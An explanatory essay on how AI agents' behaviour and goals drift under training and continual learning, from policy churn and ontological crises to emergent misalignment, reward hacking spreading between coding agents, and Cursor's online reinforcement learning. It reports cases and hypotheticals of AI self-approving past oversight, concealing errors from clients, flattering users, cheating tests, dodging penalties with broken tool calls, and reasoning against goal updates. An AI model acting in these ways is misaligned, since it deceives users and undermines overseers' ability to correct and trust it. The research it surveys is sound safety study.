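Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a single update changes what an agent would do. Their agents learned Atari games by estimating the future reward of each possible action and preferring the action with the highest estimate. The researchers compared copies of an agent's network one update apart, using game states from its stored experience. Across 15 games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of states for one type of agent, whose updates each used only 32 stored moves, and in about 6 percent for another type.

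The result surprised specialists. In an informal survey of more than 50 of them, the median guess was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the preferred action in a tenth of all states. An agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

Most of these changes don't improve the agent. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the agent's choice in about 5 percent of states. Schaul and colleagues explain this with a *null space*, a set of policies that all earn the same reward. In many game states the choice doesn't matter. Moving left and then up, for example, can lead to the same place as moving up and then left. This is reassuring only to the extent that the reward covers everything people care about. If the office assistant gets the same score whether or not it asks before sending a file,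 both behaviors lie in the same null space, and updates can switch the assistant between them.

Churn can occur even when the data doesn't shift. The flips continued at a similar rate when Schaul and colleagues froze the distribution of game states, and also when they replaced the agent's moving targets with fixed ones. Only switching from deep learning to a linear model reduced the flips drastically. The researchers propose that churn occurs because the updates are noisy and each one can affect the network's output for every state.

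These figures come from small networks, the larger with 5.5 million weights. The measure also counts every change of preferred action equally, even when the estimates for the two actions were almost tied. A language model usually samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same small change would only make one action slightly more likely. Preliminary tests on ordinary image classification found no large churn. While a network was learning to recognise handwritten digits, its preferred label for an average image changed about ten times in total.

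Tang and Berseth found churn in three more algorithms that train a separate policy network. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update may change the probability of an action, but only for states in the current batch. An update can still exceed that limit in other states, including those from earlier batches. Churn can also compound, because a change in the estimated values misdirects the next policy update, and the changed policy then distorts the next value estimates.

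When Tang and Berseth penalized changes outside the batch, scores improved on most tasks, which suggests that much of the churn was harmful. Schaul and colleagues had found that churn also helps, because a policy that keeps changing tries more things. But their agents kept most of that benefit when the network that chose the actions was refreshed only every 1,000 updates or so. Tang and Berseth also found that larger PPO networks churned more, whereas the essay on continual learning reports that larger models forget less. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference, so the two findings may be compatible, but size alone doesn't guarantee stability.

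Updates can also favour one of two equally good plans. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) analyses a toy problem in which two actions earn the same reward. Under a standard reinforcement learning rule, the action that is already more probable receives larger updates. The agent can therefore come to choose that action more often, even though its goal and the two rewards have not changed.

### The same goals with a better world model

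A plan can also change for good reasons. Some agents plan with a *world model*, a learned model of how their environment works and what their actions would cause. When the world model improves, the best plan may change.

Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and subtracts 0.3 for breaking a rule. If it asks for permission, it finishes the task 90 percent of the time, so asking is worth 9.0. It could instead take an unapproved shortcut, which breaks the rule. At first, the agent's world model gives the shortcut a 50 percent chance of working, so the shortcut is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.7, and the agent asks. After some months of experience, the estimate has risen to 95 percent. The shortcut is now worth 9.2, so the agent takes it.

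| | Asking permission | Shortcut at 50% | Shortcut at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule cost 0.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Rule cost 3 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The agent still values the task at 10 and keeping the rule at 0.3. Only p, its estimate of the chance that the shortcut works, has changed, and the new estimate may well be correct. If c is the value the agent places on keeping the rule, it takes the shortcut when 10p − c is greater than 9, which means when p is greater than 0.9 + c/10. With c at 0.3, the agent switches to the shortcut when p rises above 93 percent. With c at 3, it would never switch, because p would have to exceed 120 percent.

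A tester can't distinguish the two agents at the first stage, because both ask for permission. The result also reveals very little about c, the number of points an agent loses by breaking the rule. When the shortcut looks 50 percent likely to work, an agent asks whenever 5 − c is less than 9, which is true for every c above −4. Even an agent that gained 3 points from breaking the rule would pass. To distinguish the two agents, the tester would have to make the shortcut look almost certain to work.

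Even the agent with a rule cost of 3 will take the shortcut if the task is valuable enough. For a task worth 100, asking is worth 90, while a shortcut that works 95 percent of the time is worth 92 after subtracting the rule cost. A fixed penalty that was large enough for small tasks therefore becomes too small as the agent takes on bigger ones. An agent can also switch to the shortcut because asking becomes less likely to succeed. If staff grow tired of requests and asking succeeds only 80 percent of the time, the first agent switches when the shortcut's success rate reaches 83 percent. The agent's own earlier requests may have contributed to the staff's fatigue, which would make this a case of endogenous shift.

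After the flip, the margin is only 9.2 to 9.0, and an error of two percentage points in the estimate would remove it. Schaul and colleagues found more churn where the gap between the best and second-best action was narrower, so an agent close to its threshold might ask for permission after one update and take the shortcut after the next.

This example is idealised. A language model has no weight that stores the number 0.3, and its behaviour would probably change gradually. But someone who sees the June agent break a rule that the January agent kept may make a similar mistake in practice and conclude that its goals have changed. Goals can change too, but if the agent has only become better at predicting what works, retraining it to value the rule as much as it did before would change nothing, because it still values the rule that much.

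### Options that were missing from the test

In the worked example, the agent knew about the shortcut from the start. Learning can also reveal options that neither the agent nor its testers had thought of. Suppose the assistant discovers that the firm's approval form accepts its own login, so it can approve its own requests. This works 99 percent of the time, and if the rule only forbids acting without an approval, there is no penalty. The option is then worth 9.9, which is more than asking a manager is worth. This holds for a penalty of any size, including 3, because self-approval doesn't trigger it.

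Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), argues that this problem comes with *autonomous learning*, in which a system keeps gaining knowledge without new training data from people. His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. He says this requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Selection is easy in chess or formal proof, where a program can check the result. Elsewhere it depends on judging whether an idea makes sense, and that judgement can improve.

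A system with all three abilities keeps gaining new knowledge and therefore new options, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. He illustrates it with a fictional designer who gave humans their innate drives 100,000 years ago and tested them in Africa. A liking for sweet food worked well there, but the designer did not test it in a world with ice cream, which humans had not yet invented. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence. He places more weight on supervision during use, though he is sceptical that people can keep up with a system that learns quickly.

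The "sharp left turn" is the prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. People often support it by analogy with human evolution, but Pope (2023) rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In most species, what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, so only genetic change carries over. Pope argues that humans advanced so suddenly because culture removed this enormous inefficiency by letting them pass on part of what they had learned. Pope sees no reason to expect a comparable leap from AI training, which has no such inefficiency to remove.

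*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope sets too strict a standard by discounting evidence from evolution unless its mechanism carries over directly to AI. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. But he objects that Pope explains how humans transmit ideas and leaves out how they select and accumulate them.

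Pope's objection is mainly about how quickly an agent gains new abilities. If he is right, it will gain them gradually, and developers will have more chances to retest it. But an agent that learns slowly can still discover the approval form, and a test run before that discovery is not direct evidence of what it will do afterwards.

Byrnes himself reports a better reply to his argument, from Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge. They point out that people can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, opposes making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. Similarly, an assistant with a general aversion to escaping oversight would reject self-approval as soon as it found the form, while one that had learned only "don't act without an approval" would use it. The two would behave identically until then, so the disagreement is about which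 one training has produced.

It is also unclear how much of this can happen without changes to the weights. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that released models did not significantly accumulate ideas, though memory files and frequent retraining have since partly changed that. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that notes are not enough for truly new concepts. He imagines a language model that is trained on data containing no linear algebra and then given textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on them because, with fixed weights, it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar text again for every word it writes, in a limited number of processing steps.

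Commenters replied that a model can write down an intermediate explanation and build on it in the next step, and that training could make it better at this. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. But an option such as the approval form needs no new concepts, and an agent could record it in a single note.

### Goals written in old concepts

So far the agent's goal has kept its meaning while its world model changed, but this can fail when the agent changes its *ontology*, the set of states or objects it uses to model its environment. A goal that a programmer defined in terms of one ontology may no longer be well defined once the agent adopts another. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands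 as the movement of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it needs another way to work out which states are desirable.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the world model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its reward signal may manipulate the signal instead.

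De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Let U be a utility function that assigns a value to each state in the old ontology, and let φ map each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them. To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map in the opposite direction. A program searches for the pair of maps that best lets the old and new models reproduce each other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe.

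He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor, and the new right-hand end received the full value of 1, as one would hope. The new middle position had no clear counterpart, so the program split it almost evenly between the two old middle positions.

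This example is easy because the goal is the right-hand end, which the agent can see. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give full value to the new second position and about 0.5 to the third. The agent would then partly prefer a place that its programmer never mentioned. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it becomes computationally intractable for large models.

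*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) starts instead from a world model the agent has yet to learn. The programmer writes specifications meant to pick out the relevant objects once they appear in the model. This still works only if the specifications pick out the right objects. An office assistant might have a rule that files may go only to people "inside the firm". In January its world model contains employees and outsiders. By June it also contains contractors with company accounts, staff of a half-owned subsidiary, and clients' software agents that work in the firm's shared folders. The old rule doesn't determine which of these are inside, but the assistant will treat each as inside or outside even if nobody has decided which is correct.

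A neural network has no labelled list of states, so a change of this kind would probably be gradual and hard to locate. De Blanc's corridor example uses models small enough to write out on paper, and it provides no evidence of how often learned systems have this problem.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that errors in the world model become errors in any utility function computed from it, so it recommends that the agent update both the model and the utility function as it learns. But an agent that judges plans by its current utility function may calculate that preventing the next update would achieve more by that standard.

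## How learning in use can change the goals themselves

In the shortcut example, experience changed p, the agent's estimate that the shortcut would work, but not c, the value it placed on keeping the rule. Learning can also change c. Suppose the shortcut works 95 percent of the time from the start, so the agent takes it whenever c is below 0.5. If c falls from 3 in January to 0.4 in June, the agent stops asking for permission, although it has learned nothing new about the world. On that task, it behaves just like an agent whose estimate has improved. The difference would show in other work, because an agent that cares less about rules will break them there too.

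Researchers infer a language model's goals from how it behaves across many situations. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals could change if it keeps learning after release. The agent's job may reward conduct that its developers would have discouraged. The agent may reflect on its goals and store its conclusions. Goals may also pass between copies that share a memory or an update. Job incentives have the strongest experimental support. Experiments with several agents have shown that strategies can spread, but not that goals can. The case for reflection rests almost entirely on argument.

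### The job as another round of training

Before release, developers choose the tasks a model trains on and can remove those that reward cheating. Nobody selects tasks this way for an agent that learns at work. Its job becomes another phase of training, with the objective of doing well at whatever the job is. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales.

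In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such jobs. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 readers who chose between them. The model was then trained to make the majority's choice more probable. No step in this procedure called for false claims, and the models were instructed to be truthful, but misconduct rose in nine of ten comparisons.

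Most of the absolute changes were small. The share of one model's news posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The other model's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, while its posts became more popular. In sales, one version of the first model misrepresented products in 1.4 percent of pitches, up from 0.9 percent, but won only 50.08 percent of its contests against the untrained model, so the extra falsehoods gave it almost no advantage. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a model less honest at the task it is trained on. Dishonesty on other tasks would be better evidence of a change in goals, but El and Zou did not test for it.

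Betley and others (2025) found a change of that broader kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*. Its frequency depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

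Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got a similar result. They also repeated it on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete neutral sentences. The largest model completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat involving a gun after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both insecure-code runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one run.

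The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers began to change. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early, which in their tests avoided the effect and kept an average of 93 percent of what the models had learned. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent that learns in use. If its job stays the same for months, it keeps updating long after it has mastered the work, as the models did when the effect appeared. But real work is more varied than a set of flawed programs, so this comparison may be too pessimistic.

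*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports another large test, which used eight open models and 13 training sets, most of which contained incorrect advice or other bad answers. The test measured eight kinds of misconduct on subjects outside the training material and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that deceived in 50 percent of cases before training and 75 percent after would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts changed very little.

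The results for the most and least susceptible models are hard to interpret. The most susceptible model also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The least susceptible one has an unusual design, and the training method may have acted on too little of it to have much effect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between susceptibility and size, but none of their models had more than about 70 billion parameters, so their result doesn't contradict the pattern above 200 billion. Both studies also found that training on insecure code has little effect on smaller models. After this training, the eight models scored zero on Betley's original eight questions, but they discriminated more often, which those questions didn't detect.

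*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the misalignment but found that a few good examples could initially remove it almost at once, and it suggests that some of the effect comes from superficial features of the training data and from the choice of test. An effect that disappears so easily doesn't look like a deep change of goals, but an agent in use may not receive those good examples in its work.

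Most of these training sets were deliberately bad, so they don't resemble ordinary work. A more realistic route is *reward hacking*, where a model earns its score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success. Learning to cheat in this way can change a model's wider conduct, but doesn't always. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned to cheat when only 1 percent of their training examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning increased the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. MacDiarmid and others (2025) reported broad misalignment after a model learned to cheat in realistic coding training. However, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model to cheat at coding and found almost no extreme misalignment afterwards.

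### Conclusions the agent keeps

Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. He gives the example of people who start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. The goal of maximising welfare accounts for many of their old intuitions and gives clear answers where those intuitions were vague.

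Something similar could happen to the office assistant. Suppose its rules are to help its manager and to be honest with clients. A client asks whether an order will be late, and the manager has told the assistant not to mention delays. The assistant reasons that both rules exist to serve the firm, avoids the question, and writes a note: "When rules conflict, do what is best for the firm." It can then settle the next conflict quickly, but it may also begin to apply the note where no rules conflict. If a client pays an invoice twice, for example, the assistant may say nothing because the firm benefits, although it would have pointed out the mistake when it still followed the honesty rule.

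*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts several triggers for reflection on goals, including conflicts between them. Developers may also deliberately encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. A change of ontology, like those de Blanc describes, could prompt reflection too. The essay acknowledges that an agent might question only its subgoals and never its highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers value systematization. The argument about persistence is stronger, because an agent with memory can build on its conclusions in later sessions.

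Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a stored belief can change an agent's conduct even if its stated values stay the same. For example, an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest towards people will apply those values very differently if it concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian. He doubts that developers could selectively block such beliefs, because the agent stores them the same way it stores useful knowledge, such as where to file a report.

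Herd also thinks an agent that reflects on a mixture of beliefs and values might gradually make them more consistent, which he calls "value crystallization". The result could be better or worse than the original mixture, and he considers it hard to predict.

Herd's evidence is anecdotal. Some users reported ChatGPT characters called Nova that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and others described long conversations between language models that ended in radical statements. Herd did not try to reproduce this behaviour, but he points out that researchers could already give agents a memory, place them in a simulated text environment and observe how their beliefs and values change. Minai (2025) also reports no experiment in *Bounded Alignment*, but argues that an agent that learns throughout its life could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour through dilution or by its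 own choice.

### Spread between copies

If many copies of an assistant run on the same weights, an update based on one copy's work reaches all of them at once. If the copies instead share notes, a change spreads only when another copy reads an entry and acts on it. Alex Mallen argues that some values would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's filing does not. The known cases are indirect, with certain chatbot characters persuading users to start them up in new chats and to post text online that helps other people do the same.

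Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested a related process under controlled conditions. They trained a small open model until it often cheated on the automatic tests for its programs. They then gave other models three, five or ten of its passing solutions to different problems as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 percent of its submissions when given three of these solutions and in 85 percent when given ten. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated about 15 percent of the time with three solutions and 25 percent with ten. The cheating also spread through written plans and through a shared memory of earlier solutions.

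In a further test, each agent passed its successful solutions to the next, and only the first had received any from the original source. On hard problems, cheating continued along several of these chains and increased in some. Hu and colleagues explain when this happens with a formula like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of solutions an agent receives, θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one is a cheat, and u is its success rate when none are. If a small share x of the shared solutions are cheats, the agent has about a kx chance of receiving one, so it produces about kθx new cheats per attempt. Dividing by u gives the cheats' share of all successful solutions, so the next agent starts from a share of about Rx.

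With invented values of k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an agent that solves 80 percent of its problems has an R of about 0.6, so cheating dies out. On harder problems, where it solves only 30 percent, R is about 1.7 and cheating grows, because fewer honest solutions are mixed in with the cheats. A strategy could therefore disappear while an office's agents do routine work and spread when they move to harder tasks. The formula assumes that agents receive solutions at random and never start cheating on their own.

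The models' behaviour changed because of the text they had received, while their weights stayed the same. A model can also copy a colleague's method without adopting the colleague's aims, and some of these cheats looked like reusable testing code. There is some evidence that traits can spread through weights as well. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and others (2025), who found that misalignment can pass to a model trained on another model's outputs.

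### Why a capable agent might protect its goals

An opposing argument, which goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it can expect to achieve more of that goal if its future self still has it. Everitt and others formalised the argument for reinforcement learning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

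Suppose an agent values accurate reports, and an update would make it value the number of reports instead. It expects the following monthly results:

| | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 90 | 60 |
| All reports | 100 | 200 |

The agent rejects the update because its present goal counts accurate reports, and the update would lead to 30 fewer of them. This requires the agent to judge the future by its present goal. If it used the goal it would have after the update, it would accept, because it would expect 200 reports with the update and 100 without it. The agent must also foresee that the update would reduce accuracy. If it wrongly expected accuracy to stay the same, it would have no reason to object.

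Finally, the agent needs control over whether the update happens. In ordinary training, a separate program makes the update, and the formula for a training step has no term for the agent's opinion of the change, so an agent can lose a goal it wants to keep. It might gain some indirect control by behaving in ways that score well during training, which would leave less to correct, but it would have to know when it is in training and what the score measures.

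The argument therefore gives little reason to expect an agent's goals to withstand job incentives when an outside process updates its weights. It applies better to an agent that writes its own notes, because the agent controls what it stores. But the agent may not foresee how a note will change its goals. The assistant that wrote "do what is best for the firm" may have thought it was only clarifying its rules. Current language models also lack the single, well-defined goal that the argument usually assumes. Herd says he found no useful analysis of how a system with several competing goals would become stable. The closest work he knows of concludes only that at least the strongest goal should survive reflection, so a weaker rule that people care about might not.

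Successfully protecting an agent's goals from change is good only if the goals were right to begin with. An agent that values the rule at 0.3 when its developers wanted 3 would have the same reason to resist their correction as an agent with the right goals has to resist a harmful update.

### How far character training holds

Developers also use *character training* to try to make good values durable. It teaches a model a consistent set of principles, often from a written constitution. If these values persisted through later training, harmful job incentives would do less damage and reflection would start from better values.

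Khursheed and colleagues tested this directly on an open model with 20 billion parameters. They taught it a constitution of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, included because they are easy to measure. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

In one version, training rewarded answers to harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, up from 8 percent, while the character-trained models gave them to 60 percent. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Leaving the rule against harm out of the character training made little difference to the delay, so that rule can't have been the specific cause of the delay.

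Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, so they had not simply forgotten them. One described a homemade knife as "just a small weapon". The original model argued like this in 34 percent of cases. These arguments resemble the reinterpretation that Herd worries about, except that here the reward came first and the reasoning adapted to it.

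The other version rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on written tasks unlike those in the training, they cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training, so some of the character had survived outside the rewarded behaviour. The experiment used a single, fairly small model and unusually direct rewards for misconduct. A real job would probably reward rule-breaking less often, but it could do so for much longer.

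Earlier results are mixed in a way that fits this. Khursheed and colleagues cite studies in which the effects of constitutional training and of training against scheming largely survived further reinforcement learning, and they suggest this was because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. They also cite cases where ordinary capability training or a small share of conflicting data removed some of the effects.

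Changing the documents a model learns from has worked less well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining had given them different tendencies, and all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn to cheat without its other conduct changing if it was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's other conduct still changed when it learned to cheat.

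Another proposal is to repeat character training regularly, for instance with a short session every day before the updated agent returns to work. Khursheed and colleagues came closest to testing this in a variant that devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, while the rest rewarded cheating on code. The models cheated as often as they did without those questions. However, the questions were single exchanges and the coding tasks took many steps, so practising the rules on the coding tasks themselves might have had more effect.

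## Coding models retrained on their users every few hours

In the experiments on job incentives, researchers chose what to reward. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has instead derived rewards from programmers at work, and it has described the process for two models. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that takes a written request, edits files and runs commands.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the older of the two loops. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. When the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor logs which suggestions users accept and reject, updates the model and releases the new version. Users' reactions to that version supply the data for the next update. In September 2025,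 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### The price of a rejected suggestion

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Jain illustrates the reward with three numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows none. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

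Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The expected reward is 0.15 at 40 percent and −0.15 at 10 percent. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

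The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old accept rate was 30 percent, users would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487. Nearly all of the increase in accept rate would come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

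### Code that the model helped to write

Tab's training relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. Let s be the state of the user's code, a the model's action (a suggestion, or none), R the reward, and π(a | s, θ) the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. The gradient of the average reward J is then

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)], with s drawn from P and a from π

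The term ∇log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of action a. For each logged action, training moves the weights in that direction if the reward was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative.

The formula requires *on-policy data*, meaning the logged actions must come from the version of the model being trained. After an update, the log contains the previous version's actions, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh data. Reusing an old log could push a behavior too far. For example, if short suggestions did well in the log, repeated updates on it would keep making suggestions shorter even after users had begun to reject them.

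The distribution of code states, P, does not depend on θ, so the formula leaves out the model's effect on users' code, even though every accepted suggestion becomes part of that code. Suppose Tab suggests one of two equally good ways to handle errors, and the programmer accepts it. The file now contains that pattern, so Tab assigns it a higher probability in the next function, and the programmer has a reason to accept it again for consistency. Because of this feedback loop, an example of performative prediction, a rise in the accept rate over several months may mean that the model has improved or that the code has become more like its suggestions.

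If P did depend on the weights, the gradient would have a second term, E[∇log P(s | θ) · R(s, a)], which would reward the model for bringing about code in which its suggestions succeed. Leaving this term out makes the formula less accurate but is probably safer, because the model has less direct incentive to make programmers' code predictable. Choosing between versions by their delayed results could bring the incentive back, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Jain does not report how much Tab has changed the code its users write.

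### The five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated projects, where they can reproduce the computer fairly well but not the person who directs the agent. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current snapshot to users and collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from their interactions with it.
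2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through its test suites to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new snapshot replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and the tests have to fit into that time. One test, CursorBench, takes its tasks mostly from Cursor's own code, which the company keeps out of training, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. A model is therefore less likely to score well just because it has seen the answers. But fixed tasks don't follow changes in what users ask for. In a September note reproduced in Releasebot's *Cursor Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Cursor wrote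 that such tests often consist of hard problems and don't reflect the true distribution of user requests.

Jackson and colleagues report three gains for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and the post gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error. The first two measures also depend on the kind of user response that the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code itself improved.

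### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and never received a negative reward for them. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success, attempting the task earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0.

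Training could make broken calls more likely even though it discarded the examples containing them, probably because failed attempts lowered the probability of an honest attempt. The probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, so the other options, including broken calls, became more probable. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples, so that making one no longer avoided a bad score. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

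The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions are useful because a request can be ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask rather than edit never reversed, and Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits without a correction. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

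They do not describe the quirk, but a reward that compared each edit only with the average edit would have this effect. If three kinds of edit score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training discourages the weakest kind and the model asks questions instead. The remaining edits then average 0.75, so the middle kind is below average too. Training would keep discouraging the worst kind of edit, however good the remaining edits were.

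The office assistant learned to ask too few questions, and Composer learned to ask too many. In both cases, the number of questions depended on how asking affected the reward, not on how often a question was needed. Robinson says Cursor now also tests when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision, though users differ in how much questioning they want.

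### Faults that users reward

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of loop because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and calculates rewards. They also argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

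This is convincing for cheats that depend on finding a hidden answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. A customer who asks for a new feature usually has no finished version for the model to find. But Cursor caught both cheats with automated monitoring, so engineers can also detect cheating in a simulation if they monitor more than the score.

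The argument is weaker for other faults, because users can penalise only what they notice and dislike. A programmer may keep an edit because it is correct, or because fixing it would take longer than putting up with it. An edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the codebase for months and count as a success. Engineers discovered even the clarifying questions by monitoring the edit rate, while the reward was still encouraging those questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward accurately captures what users want.

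Users may also like a fault in a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, rather than updating it in a continuous loop.

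The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

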